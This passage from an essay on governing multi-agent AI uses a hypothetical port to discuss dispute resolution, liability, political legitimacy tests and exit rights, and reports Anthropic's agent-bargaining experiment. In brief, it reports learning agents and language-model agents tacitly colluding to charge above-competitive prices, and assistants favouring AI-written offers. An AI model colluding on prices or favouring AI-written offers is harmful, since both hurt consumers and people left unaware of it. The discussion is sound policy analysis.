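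The banking dispute is a hypothetical example of a design. For *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang have published a plan for an experiment with 200 agents, including five that vote as a bloc, over 200 rounds. They predict that the panel will respond within two rounds of rule-making after an alert. When they published the plan in April 2026, they had not yet chosen the main language model. The simulated judges follow fixed decision rules, so even a successful run would not show whether human judges can be fair, consistent or quick enough.

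### Juries drawn from a crowd

Chaffer and colleagues base their proposal partly on Kleros, a decentralised dispute resolution service that runs on a blockchain and draws jurors by lot. Kleros has been used in real disputes. In an early trial, people submitted pictures of dogs to a list, and others could challenge a picture by putting down a deposit. Anyone who got a picture that "clearly" showed a cat onto the list could also claim a reward. One participant got a picture of a white cat in the snow past the challengers and claimed it. Kleros refused to pay, arguing that the cat was not clear enough, and the jurors agreed.

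Everybody knew what was in the picture, so the dispute was about what "clearly" meant. The case shows that such a system can take evidence and produce an enforceable ruling on an ambiguous rule. But Kleros was a party to a case before its own jurors, so the case is poor evidence of independence.

*Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) identifies two further weaknesses in such services. Jurors may be untrained, and the same person can be drawn more than once for a case, which gives them more influence over the result. Kleros also rewards jurors who vote with the majority at the expense of those who do not. This discourages careless voting, but it also gives a juror whose reading is unusual but correct a reason to hide it. If the jurors were AI agents running on the same model, they might all make the same mistake and be rewarded for it.

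A smart contract can enforce only what someone has written into it. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023), which discusses organisations that run partly on smart contracts, points out that members fall back on ordinary courts for everything else. It lists as an open question how well these dispute systems have worked.

For disputes between fast-moving agents, Chaffer and colleagues draw on a three-level proposal from Google DeepMind researchers. Automated overseers watch for violations, automated controls can pause a transaction while preserving the evidence, and human experts decide new or high-stakes cases. At the port, software could hold a disputed booking within a second, and a person could decide it within the hour. Chaffer and colleagues include the three levels in their framework but do not test them.

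### A verifier that has to give reasons

In Ghoroghi's building, a verifier independent of all the agents checks cooling plans and has to explain its refusals. Four seconds after receiving the operator's first plan, it returns a refusal that names both rules the plan would break, identifies which takes priority and states the margin of error. The operator's agent can then fix the plan without guessing what went wrong.

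If the operator thinks the refusal is mistaken, it can appeal to a separate audit institution. People there decide, using the verifier's past prediction errors as evidence, and the operator receives compensation if a faulty sensor or outdated model caused the refusal. However, the grid contract requires an answer within 60 seconds, so an appeal would come too late to save the deal and could only compensate for the loss and prevent the next mistake. Ghoroghi also wants a remedy for people whom the verifier fails to protect, such as tenants in an overheated room, but leaves the details to future research.

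Nobody has built this system. Ghoroghi has written out the example's rules and messages in machine-readable form. This shows that one event can be described precisely, but it doesn't show that the verifier would judge real events well.

The three approaches suit different disputes. A verifier could check whether a booking exceeds 60 minutes and explain a refusal at once. It would help less with interpreting "at a time", which a human panel from outside the port could decide once and record as a precedent. Jurors drawn from a large crowd might handle small claims that do not justify a panel. Under any of these approaches, the port would need to separate those who judge disputes from those who can change the rules.

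### When the harm comes from several companies' agents

A dispute can also involve someone outside the federation. Suppose C's agent extends an inspection at berth 2, and A's agent accepts the extension but updates the shared calendar a minute late. B's agent reads the old entry and sends a ship in. Although each agent did what its own company's rules allowed, the ships collide and injure a truck driver on the quay who has no contract with any of the companies.

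Srinivasan argues that current liability law assumes a simpler situation, in which one company builds an AI system, another deploys it and a user directs it. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This stops A, B and C from blaming their software, but it does not determine which of them should pay.

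Older legal doctrines leave gaps as well:

- **Defective parts.** Product law can hold the company that assembles a product responsible for how its parts work together. But here the agents chose one another while they were running, and it is unclear whether any company counts as the assembler.
- **Responsibility for an agent's acts.** An employer is generally liable for what an employee does within the job. Applying this to AI agents requires someone who authorised the act, and a chain of hand-offs between companies may have no such person.
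- **Shared fault.** A court can hold several wrongdoers liable for one injury, but it needs evidence of what each contributed. Companies often keep no record of what their agents told each other.

Srinivasan reasons from legal doctrine and cites no court decision on such a case, so courts may find ways to adapt. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, should help some victims. It covers software, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and holds companies jointly responsible when they are liable for the same damage. But a claimant must still prove that a product was defective or persuade a court to presume that it was. That could be difficult if every agent worked as designed and only the combination was dangerous.

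Srinivasan proposes three changes. Companies should have to log every hand-off between agents, including the instructions and results. Each agent should have a verifiable identity linked to its developer. Legislators should decide in advance how to divide liability when agents from different companies combine without a person's approval.

The choice of rule could greatly affect how much the driver is paid. Suppose the injury costs €90,000, a court puts A's share of the fault at 50%, B's at 30% and C's at 20%, and A is bankrupt. If each company pays only its own share, the driver gets €45,000. Under joint and several liability, B or C has to pay the full €90,000 and then try to recover the other companies' shares from them. A third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is responsible unless it can prove otherwise. The driver would then know whom to sue if one agent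 were clearly coordinating the others, but none at the port was.

People also have to know that something went wrong. Baronchelli describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude agents traded goods for 69 of the company's employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger agent did. A seller who never sees the other price has no reason to complain, and no one could detect the disadvantage from a log of that seller's deal alone.

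Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to correct it. A court can order A, B and C to compensate the driver, but the collision came from the way their agents share a calendar, and no company can change that alone. The port could name an office that accepts complaints from outsiders, can suspend a dangerous procedure and must refer it to the adjudicator. Without such an office, the driver might win the full €90,000 while the agents kept sending ships to berths based on old calendar entries.

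## When one group may bind another to shared rules

An adjudicator can tell the customs broker C what the port's rules require, but not necessarily why C should obey rules that carriers A and B passed over its objection. Imposition means making a group subject to a rule it did not accept, by command, by majority vote or by making the rule too hard to refuse. Any federation that acts without unanimity will impose rules on some of its members. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when this is legitimate, meaning that the group imposing the rule has the right to do so as well as the power. They mostly had states and citizens in mind, so before the port can apply these tests, it has to decide who takes the citizen's place.

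### Whose claims count

On the simplest view, AI agents have no claims of their own. If a rule wastes the time of A's nine agents, A bears the loss, and the port must justify the rule to the people behind A. The law has long treated other nonhuman entities in a similar way. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a legal article on the history of such entities, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All held legal status through human officeholders, whom a court could question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse this pattern by acting without legal status, sometimes with no identifiable human in the responsible role. The article concludes that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement.

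List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives groups a larger role. He argues that some groups are real agents because nobody can explain their behaviour otherwise. He defines an agent as anything that has some representation of how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue them. A well-organised company meets these conditions, but pedestrians who happen to share a street do not meet them as a group. Villagers who cooperate on a public good also remain separate agents.

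Enclave A probably qualifies by this standard. Its agents share a picture of the berths, aim to shorten the delays of A's ships, and book accordingly. The federation may not qualify if it is only a calendar and some rules, with three companies pursuing different aims. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about swarms of AI agents, List calls groups such as the Catholic Church the first artificial agents. He suggests using the law's long experience with corporations as a template for AI, though he doesn't expect all of it to apply.

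Being an agent does not by itself give a group claims against others. List distinguishes rights that protect somebody who matters in their own right from derivative rights, which are justified by their usefulness to others. A university, for example, needs the right to sign contracts so that it can employ teachers, and this right does not depend on the university being able to suffer. He proposes that companies and AI systems may hold derivative rights when this benefits people or other beings that matter in themselves. He suggests that an entity must have at least the potential for conscious experience to matter in itself, and he thought the AI systems of 2021 lacked that potential. His judgement about those systems relies on a disputed theory about which physical systems can be conscious, so it is less secure than the distinction between the two kinds of rights.

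If only principals have claims, the port consults the three companies and treats any vote among agents as a way to collect the companies' opinions. Company A then gains nothing by running more agents.

If enclaves can hold derivative rights, the port might let enclave A own a deposit that pays for damage, receive notice of new rules and contest them. List would attach duties too, and wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, can be held responsible for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

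If individual agents have claims, somebody has to count the agents. *How to Count AIs* points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances of different models. Through copying, nine claimants could become 900 overnight. Whether AI agents should get a vote also depends on what a vote is for. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that only agents can have a vote, and that some beings with interests are not agents. AI agents may be the opposite case, agents without interests. They might then get a vote if voting depends on the ability to act, but not if it depends on having interests.

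In the cases below, the claims belong to the companies and the people behind them. Recognising AI agents' claims as well would add claimants, but the port would still need a test of whether it had treated them legitimately.

### Consent and the cost of refusing

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) holds that nobody can come under another's political power without their consent. It also holds that people who agree to form a community thereby agree to follow its majority, because a community that needed everyone's agreement for every decision could hardly act.

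Suppose C signed a charter under which any two of the three companies may "set rules for the use of the berths". C then has to obey a berth rule that it voted against, just as someone has to keep a promise that turns out to be inconvenient. This test is appealing because C's obligation comes from C's own act, so nobody has to persuade C that the rule is wise or claim to know C's interests better than C does.

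David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying there, since his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Carrier D is in much the same position when it accepts the 60-minute limit, because it has no other port within reach. Defenders of consent can insist that it counts only when there was a reasonable alternative, but then few governments have ever ruled by consent, and many companies that accept a large platform's terms have not consented to them.

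AI agents make it easier to obtain apparent consent, because an agent can accept a page of new terms in the second it takes to book a berth. Whether that acceptance binds the agent's company depends on what authority the company delegated to it. A port that relies on consent should get it from someone who has the authority to give it and a realistic chance to refuse.

### A say for everyone affected

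*The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces a second test to the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. In the modern version, which *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) examines, anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The best argument for this comes from cases in which a few people make an agreement that burdens others. For example, if only the signatories had to consent to A and B's private 90-minute contract, nobody would ask C, whose inspections it delays.

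Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) takes the idea to its conclusion. Suppose the port votes on unloading ships at night. People who live near the quay lose sleep if the proposal passes, and truck drivers lose the chance of night work if it fails. Nobody can say whom the decision affects until the port has made it, but the decision depends on who votes. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. The port could also vote on different proposals, such as closing the harbour, so he includes everyone whom those might affect as well. Virtually everyone would then have a vote on virtually everything. Since this is hardly practical, he considers substitutes, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

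*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and uses it against the principle. The principle was supposed to settle where one decision-making group ends and another begins, but on this reading the group includes everybody, so it has no boundary. The article also asks why votes should be equal if they rest on interests, since some people have far more at stake than others. *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* accepts that votes should be unequal and defends weighting each person's vote solely by how much the decision affects them.

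*Defining the demos* argues that a group may make its own decisions, much as individuals may run their own lives, as long as there are limits on what it does to others. At the port, this would mean setting a rule against private contracts that delay a third company by more than, say, 15 minutes, instead of giving C a vote on every contract between A and B.

### A say for everyone coerced

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) relies on a narrower principle, which gives a say to those whom a political authority coerces. He starts from personal autonomy, the ability to set one's own projects and direct one's own life. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that autonomy requires adequate mental capacities, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from another person's will. Coercion always violates this independence, though it sometimes leaves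 the other two conditions intact. For example, a slave whose master allows plenty of good options is still subject to the master's will.

Abizadeh concludes that whoever coerces people must either stop or justify the coercion to them as free and equal persons. For liberals, it is enough that a good justification exists that takes everyone's interests into account. Democrats also require that the people being coerced can take part in making the decision, so an enlightened autocrat's wise decrees do not meet the democratic standard. A simple majority vote also fails to meet it if a permanent majority imposes its wishes on a permanent minority without giving reasons.

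Coercion here includes removing an option or threatening a penalty for choosing it. At the port, booking software that rejects a 90-minute request removes an option, and a fine for overstaying attaches a penalty to one.

Abizadeh uses the argument to deny that a state may control its borders without consulting foreigners, and the same reasoning applies to carrier D. If A, B and C vote to keep D out, they exercise power over a company that has no vote because they keep it out. They can't defend this as the will of the members, because who should be a member is what is in dispute. Voting on membership would require an earlier decision about who may vote on it, and so on without end. He concludes that outsiders must either share control of entry or take part in a wider process that delegates control to the members.

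*Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (Miller 2010) answers that preventing someone from doing one thing is different from coercing them and need not undermine their autonomy. If D can use three other ports, being kept out of this one restricts its freedom but doesn't give it a right to vote there. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that coercion needs democratic approval only from people subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. D would meet that condition if it had to use this port for years, but a ship sheltering from one storm would not.

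A principle closely related to Abizadeh's gives a say to everyone subject to the law. *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) finds serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle, and proposes treating it as one part of the wider principle that everyone affected should have a say.

Abizadeh's argument is also harder to apply to companies, because it rests on personal autonomy and a shipping company has no life of its own to direct. The argument therefore protects C's owners and staff, and it weakens as a rule's effect on their lives becomes more remote. A 60-minute berth limit affects a person's life far less than deportation does.

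### Freedom from unchecked power

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) holds that a slave is unfree even if a kind master doesn't interfere with him for years, because the master could interfere at any time and nothing forces him to consider the slave's interests. Pettit calls this domination. But people who control a government can be subject to its laws without being dominated, even though the laws interfere with what they do.

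This approach has the advantage of identifying a danger before any harm occurs. If A can rewrite the booking software whenever it likes, B and C depend on A's goodwill even if A has never abused its position. They may start to avoid disputes with A for that reason alone, and this would not show up in any record of A's conduct.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit offers the rough check that a person who loses a decision should be able to put it down to bad luck and not to a hostile will. C might reasonably blame luck if it wins some votes and loses others, but luck is a poor explanation if A and B outvote it every time carriers and inspectors want different things.

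Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) argues that the standard cannot be met. Whatever restrains a powerful party must itself be powerful. An adjudicator may restrain A, and the companies may restrain the adjudicator, but a coalition strong enough to enforce the rules could also ignore them. If the mere possibility of a hostile coalition counts as domination, everyone is always dominated.

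Pettit's defenders can answer that domination comes in degrees, and that a hundred people with different interests can't combine as easily as one person can act. This answer works less well for AI agents that share a model or an owner, because they can combine easily.

### Rules that help people act on their own reasons

Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one party normally has authority over another if the second would follow the reasons that already apply to it better by obeying than by deciding for itself. This test has little to do with voting.

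Every company at the port already has a reason to avoid congestion. But the right time for A's ship to leave depends on when B's and C's agents expect it to leave, and no company can work this out alone. A common limit helps each company act on the reason it already has. Expertise can justify authority in the same way, as when a harbour pilot knows where the channel is shallow. Raz adds that subjects should let the authority's instruction replace their own calculation. An agent that reconsiders the limit before every booking brings back the uncertainty the limit was meant to remove.

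Stephen Darwall's *Authority and Reasons* (2010) objects that being worth obeying does not give anybody a right to obedience. If A schedules ships brilliantly, C would be sensible to follow A's suggestions, but C does not wrong A by ignoring them. Raz can reply that his test excludes matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. The order in which a company handles its own work might be such a matter. Where the test does apply, however, it still gives authority to people whom nobody chose.

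### Four cases

We can compare the tests on four rules at the port. All three companies vote on the first three rules, and C votes against each one. C has signed the charter that allows two companies to set rules for using the berths.

- **A limit that relieves congestion.** A 60-minute limit cuts each company's average wait from five hours to three.
- **A's software.** A and B require C to book through A's software, which A can change at any time and which shows A all of C's inspection plans.
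- **A fee that only C pays.** A and B vote for a fee of €200 per customs inspection. C carries out 300 inspections a year, so it pays €60,000, which A and B share equally.
- **A's message format.** A has grown until it carries 80% of the port's cargo. Without any vote, it announces that it will deal only with agents that use its own message format.

The table covers only the companies' claims. If the port also counted nearby residents and truck drivers, Goodin's test would be much harder to pass in every case.

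| Test | Congestion limit | A's software | Fee on C | A's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (Locke) | Passes under the charter | Fails: the charter covers berths, not C's software | Fails unless the charter allows such fees | Passes formally, but fails if B and C cannot afford to refuse |
| A say for everyone affected (Goodin) | Passes | Passes with equal votes; uncertain if votes depend on stakes | Passes with equal votes; fails if votes depend on stakes | Fails |
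| A say for everyone coerced (Abizadeh) | Passes if A and B hear C and give reasons | Fails if the carriers routinely outvote C without giving reasons | Fails on the same condition | Probably does not apply |
| Freedom from unchecked power (Pettit) | Passes if C can contest the rule | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Helping subjects follow their own reasons (Raz) | Passes | Passes if it serves C better than C's own software | Fails unless C already had reason to pay | Passes if a common format saves B and C more than switching costs |

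The congestion limit does well on every test, but it does well on consent only because C signed the charter. If C had not signed it, the limit would fail Locke's consent test even though C waits two hours less than before. That test depends on what C did in the past, so a benefit C receives now cannot make up for missing consent.

The tests differ most on A's software. If it reduces errors in C's bookings from 6% to 2%, C has a strong reason to use it under Raz's test, because C does better by obeying. Under Pettit's test, the improvement hardly matters, because the rule gives A the power to start delaying C's inspections at any time. The port can avoid choosing between the tests if an independent operator runs the software and C can reject updates. C would then keep most of the benefit without depending on A's goodwill.

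C had a vote on the fee, which is enough if a say means one equal vote. If votes depend on stakes, C stands to lose €60,000 a year, while A and B stand to gain €30,000 each. The total at stake is €120,000, and C's share of the vote is

60,000 / 120,000 = 50%

so A and B cannot outvote it. The same is true of any payment that only moves money from one side to the other, because what the payer loses always equals what the recipients gain.

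Weighted votes protect a member against simple transfers, but not against projects that benefit others more than they cost that member. If the money paid for a crane worth €50,000 a year to each carrier, the total at stake would be €160,000 and C's share would fall to 37.5%. A and B could then make C pay for a crane that it doesn't use. Stakes would also be hard to measure, since every company would have an incentive to exaggerate its own.

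Raz's test could support the fee if C's inspections damage the quay and each repair costs €200. C would already have a reason to pay for the damage, and the fee would only set the amount. A burden that falls on one group is therefore not always unfair, but the companies that impose it should have to show what it is for.

A seems not to need anyone's permission for its message format, since it is deciding about its own trade and nobody forces B or C to deal with it. Abizadeh's argument concerns political power, which rests ultimately on force, so it probably doesn't apply here. But his definition of a threat is broad enough that someone could argue it does, since A announces what it will do in order to stop the others from using their own formats. Pettit's test applies more clearly, because A can change the format next month and the others will have to follow.

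B and C have a reason to share some format with their largest trading partner, but they have a reason to prefer A's format mainly because A refuses to accept any other. A company cannot create its own authority by making disobedience expensive, so Raz's test should count only the saving from a common format. Any format that all three companies agreed on might produce that saving. Even if A's format passes the test, that doesn't show that A should have chosen it alone.

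### Terms that nobody authorised

A's format has an author. Baronchelli considers the harder case of standard terms that emerge from bargains between AI agents. The argument draws on Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) called a representative the "actor" and the person represented the "author". An AI agent and its principal fit this description well, so every bargain between agents has an author on each side, but the standard terms that emerge have none.

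Markets provide some evidence of how this can happen. Baronchelli cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions altered how far prices rose. A company could therefore benefit from something close to a price agreement that nobody there intended and that left no messages for an investigator to find.

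Suppose the port lets agents trade berth slots. The usual price settles at €400, and it becomes normal for sellers to keep the right to cancel until an hour before the slot. C's agent accepts these terms every time because no seller offers anything else. C has authorised each purchase, but it never authorised a market in which only sellers can cancel.

Most of the tests are hard to apply here because they assume that somebody made the rule. Nobody held a vote in which C could have had a say, or gave C an instruction to obey. Pettit holds that only an agent, whether a person or an organised group, can dominate, and that a system or network cannot. A market isn't an agent under List's conditions because it has no goals of its own, so nobody dominates C through the usual terms. Yet those terms limit C about as much as a vote by A and B would.

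The port can make the tests apply again by giving somebody the power to change these terms. If the federation may regulate cancellations, leaving them alone is also a decision, and C can demand reasons for it, a say in it and a way to challenge it. The federation could require that buyers and sellers have the same right to cancel, and leave the rest, including prices, to the agents.

Some people may lose out before any bargaining starts. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language-model assistants chose between comparable products and papers. The assistants preferred those with descriptions written by language models, and did so more strongly than human evaluators. If C's agent chose suppliers this way, a repair firm that wrote its own offers could lose work to one that used an AI agent, even though nobody had required the firm to use one.

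### Bargaining through a weaker agent

Even people who have an agent may depend on its quality. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this in the market that produced the two prices for a broken bicycle. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

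Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller and less capable model. Employees exchanged goods only after one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The losses of people with weaker agents were therefore simulated, although the goods and the owners' wishes were real.

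| Measure | Result for people with the stronger agent |
|---|---|
| Number of deals | 2.07 more per person |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is the midpoint of 7 | 4.05, against 4.06 for the weaker agent |

The average price was $20.05, so the stronger agent was worth about 13% of that to a seller and 12% to a buyer. Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their goods sold, how much they received after allowing for higher asking prices, or how much they paid. If this holds elsewhere, C cannot make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain harder.

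The nearly identical fairness ratings support Anthropic's conclusion that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, although a person can think a price fair without knowing that a stronger agent would have got a better one. The rankings are weaker support, because of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred the stronger agent's result and 11 the weaker agent's. At least 20 would have had to prefer the stronger agent's result for a standard test to rule out chance, so many of them may have sensed a difference that the survey was too small to confirm.

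To see what such a gap could mean at the port, suppose C buys 1,250 slots a year at about €400 and a weaker agent makes it pay 12% more. The extra cost is

1,250 × €400 × 0.12 = €60,000

which is as much as the fee that A and B voted for. C would challenge the fee at once, but it might pay the higher prices for years. Colleagues selling each other used goods are a poor guide to prices at a port, so the 12% only illustrates the problem.

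A might reply that some companies have always had better negotiators, and that a bad bargain is not an imposition. This seems right for a single deal, but it is less persuasive if C cannot discover the disadvantage, if its supplier will not sell it a better model, or if the terms that stronger agents win become standard for everyone. In each case, C's agreement is weaker evidence that it accepts the terms. The port could publish recent prices for similar slots and let each company have a second model replay a sample of its bargains to see whether the results differ.

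### Warning signs

Five features should make the port suspicious of a rule that one group imposes on another:

- The group had no voice in making it.
- The burden falls on that group alone.
- There is no appeal.
- There is no way to revise the rule.
- Refusing it would be very costly.

No single feature proves that a rule is illegitimate, as the fee for repairing the quay shows, but a rule with all five fails most of the tests. A group's agreement means little if refusing would ruin it, and consent a company gave years ago supports a rule less and less if nobody can revisit it. A group without a voice lacks the say that Goodin and Abizadeh require. A group that cannot appeal depends on the goodwill of whoever made the rule, which is domination in Pettit's sense. A burden that falls on one group alone suggests that those who chose the rule did not have to bear it.

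Raz's test is the exception, because a rule could have all five features and still pass. Suppose C fumigates cargo with a poisonous gas, and the harbour master forbids it to open containers when the wind blows towards the quay. Only C has to obey. Nobody asked C first, it cannot appeal or change the rule, and it would lose its place at the port if it refused. But C has an overwhelming reason not to poison its own inspectors, and the harbour master measures the wind better than C. By obeying, C does what it already had reason to do. For Raz that would normally be enough, so he would reject the list as a set of conditions for legitimate authority.

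He could still use parts of it as evidence. If C switched to a harmless gas, the rule would no longer help C, and the harbour master might never find out without an appeal or a procedure for revising the rule.

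## When outsiders may interfere in a group's internal rules

The harbour master's ban on opening fumigated containers restricts customs broker C's internal operations, mainly to protect C's own inspectors. Outsiders have much less reason to interfere with most of an enclave's internal rules.

Suppose one of carrier B's three teams belongs to E, a small ferry company that joined B's enclave because it couldn't get berths alone. B's internal rules put E's ships last in B's queue and forbid E's three agents from exchanging messages with agents outside the enclave. E dislikes both rules, but neither conflicts with the 60-minute limit or any other rule about berths. Carriers A and C and the federation have to decide whether they may interfere.

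### The case for leaving groups alone

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a society in which anyone may found a community and try to persuade others to join. People try out communities and leave or alter the ones that don't suit them. Some communities die out, while others attract members and imitators. Nozick argues that people want to live in different ways, and that even if one way of life were best for everybody, nobody could reliably work it out in advance. At the port, A could send its largest ships in first while B gave priority to perishable cargo. After a year they could compare delays and learn much more than they would from a single compulsory queue.

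The communities may restrict their members' freedom. Nozick thinks that a state should let people opt out of a scheme for sharing wealth, but that a small commune may require every member to share. Members of a commune have to live alongside anyone who refuses, and they may own the land jointly. B could defend its queue in a similar way, since a team that ignored the queue would delay the other two. Nozick adds that people who move to a privately owned town have no right to a say in running it unless the owner's rules grant one. On this view, E has no grounds to complain that it lacks a vote in B's enclave.

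The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would have outsiders do even less. *The Liberal Archipelago* describes a free society as many competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. An earlier essay, *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (Kukathas 2001), compares two imaginary societies that both condemn aggression. In the Federation of Liberty, each community runs its own affairs, and outsiders may use force only in self-defence or on behalf of a victim who asks them to. Some communities may hold members against their will or even practise slavery. In the Union of Liberty, nobody may lose their liberty without consenting, and outsiders may intervene to prevent it. The Union needs a court with final authority to decide what liberty means and when intervention is lawful, and Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture that court.

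He prefers the Federation, though he admits that it might contain very little liberty. A greater power created to stop abuses may commit its own, and he points out that the most libertarian constitution the world has known coexisted with slavery. This works better as a warning about the court than as a defence of the communities, because the court might do harm one day, while a slave in the Federation is already suffering it. And if he means the United States, a central government ended slavery there, by war.

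Nozick and Kukathas both rely on members being able to leave, but they disagree about who should guarantee it. Nozick wants a minimal state to do so, one that protects people from force and theft and enforces contracts. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas objects that even this state has to collect taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little surplus. It would also have to decide what a right to leave requires. The federation has the same difficulty with E. It can easily promise that nobody will force E to return to B, but to make sure E can leave, it would have to inspect B's rules.

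### Minorities within minorities

Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, argues that if a group deserves protection from the majority around it, its own weaker members may deserve protection from the group. Being able to leave does not show that they stay voluntarily, since they may lose their family and religion if they go. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, cites Green's later work as an influential critique of the idea that people can leave a culture the way customers leave a shop.

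Susan Moller Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) applies this to women. Girls who get less schooling, marry early and grow up expecting to serve others are often the least able to leave, although they may have the most reason to. Okin also questions the focus on helping women leave when they could have a stronger voice where they are. In *Krytycznie o „wyjściu”*, Dudek (2014) points out that if the state stays out of a group because its members can leave, they have to leave to enjoy the rights that other citizens already have.

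Kukathas holds that a person is free to leave as long as nobody physically restrains them, however hard leaving would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* describes this view as extreme. The test is easy to apply, but it counts a destitute and terrified wife as free to leave the husband who torments her. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but argue that people also need the capability to leave.

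The political theorist William Galston makes this more precise with four conditions, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free enough from brainwashing to act on their assessment, and be able to take part in another way of life.

Zucker adds that scholars have overlooked how the state itself helps make women vulnerable within their groups, and that recognising this reveals options besides leaving the group alone or overriding it. The port should first check whether the federation's own rules helped make E vulnerable. If the federation gives berths only to enclaves with at least nine agents, that rule drove E into B's enclave. The federation could let E book directly without changing B's queue.

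### What E needs in order to leave

Galston was thinking of people, so his conditions need some adapting. The decision to leave belongs to E as a company, because its agents act on its behalf. But E learns about its options largely through those agents, and B's ban on outside messages would stop them from receiving a better offer from A. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), a blog post sympathetic to Nozick's idea, concedes that communities may keep their members from learning about life outside.

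Even if E knew about the offer, it would need several things that B may control:

| What E needs | How B could withhold it | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data, such as bookings and cargo records | Hand it over in a form that other software cannot read | A common format, with a deadline |
| Its agents' memory of berths, crews and customers | Claim that all of it is confidential | Keep E's notes separate from B's from the start |
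| Credentials for booking | Revoke them, and every booking made with them, when E gives notice | New credentials from the federation before the old ones end |
| A reputation for leaving berths on time | Record it only under B's name | Signed records that E can take with it |
| Somewhere else to go | Offer discounts to enclaves that refuse B's former members | A right to book directly |

B may have good reasons to withhold some of this. E's agents may remember the prices that B's other customers pay, and B should not have to give those to a competitor. E and B should separate the agents' memories from the beginning, because sorting them after a quarrel has started would be difficult.

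The cost of leaving determines how badly B can treat E. Suppose E would have to spend €8,000 on converting its data and €12,000 on higher fees until it had built up a new record, and would lose €20,000 of trade during the move. Leaving would then cost €40,000. If B's rules cost E b euros a month, and E looks T months ahead, leaving pays only when

b × T > 40,000

With T = 12, B can impose costs of up to about €3,333 a month before E has a reason to leave. If portable records and direct booking reduced the cost of leaving to €10,000, that limit would fall to about €833. The port would have given E considerable protection without changing any of B's rules. The calculation assumes that E would be treated well elsewhere. If every enclave put small companies last, E would be no better off leaving B, however little it cost to leave.

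B can also remove the right to leave in practice while keeping it in the written rules. It might keep a clause allowing any member to leave at any time, but add a six-month notice period, a departure fee and a security review of each agent's memory, all for plausible reasons. An inspector who read only that clause would find nothing wrong. A better check would be a yearly trial in which E moved one agent to a separate account and used it to book a berth. If that took two days, E could probably leave in practice, but if it took three months, the clause would give E little protection.

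### Four grounds for interference

Liberals disagree about what else outsiders may demand, and Parekh's *Varied Moral World* describes a range of positions. Michael Oakeshott and John Gray ask only that groups meet basic standards of civility, such as not committing murder or inciting hatred of outsiders. Kukathas also expects groups to let dissenters leave, and Will Kymlicka wants them to respect basic liberties and sexual equality internally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick later held that any society may use coercion only to enforce a basic set of rights against interference.

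The port could recognise four grounds, each with its own standard of evidence. The table applies them to four other rules that B might have:

| Ground | B's internal rule | Evidence needed | Least intrusive response | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Keep unwanted bookings until the last minute | Records showing that this left berths empty while others waited | A fee for late cancellation | The adjudicator |
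| Severe harm to members | E's ships wait last even in a storm | Ship and weather logs, and accounts from crew whom B cannot punish | Ships in danger go first | A panel from outside the port |
| Breach of a protected federation rule | E may not take complaints to the adjudicator | Both texts, and a case in which B applied its rule | Treat that clause as void | The adjudicator |
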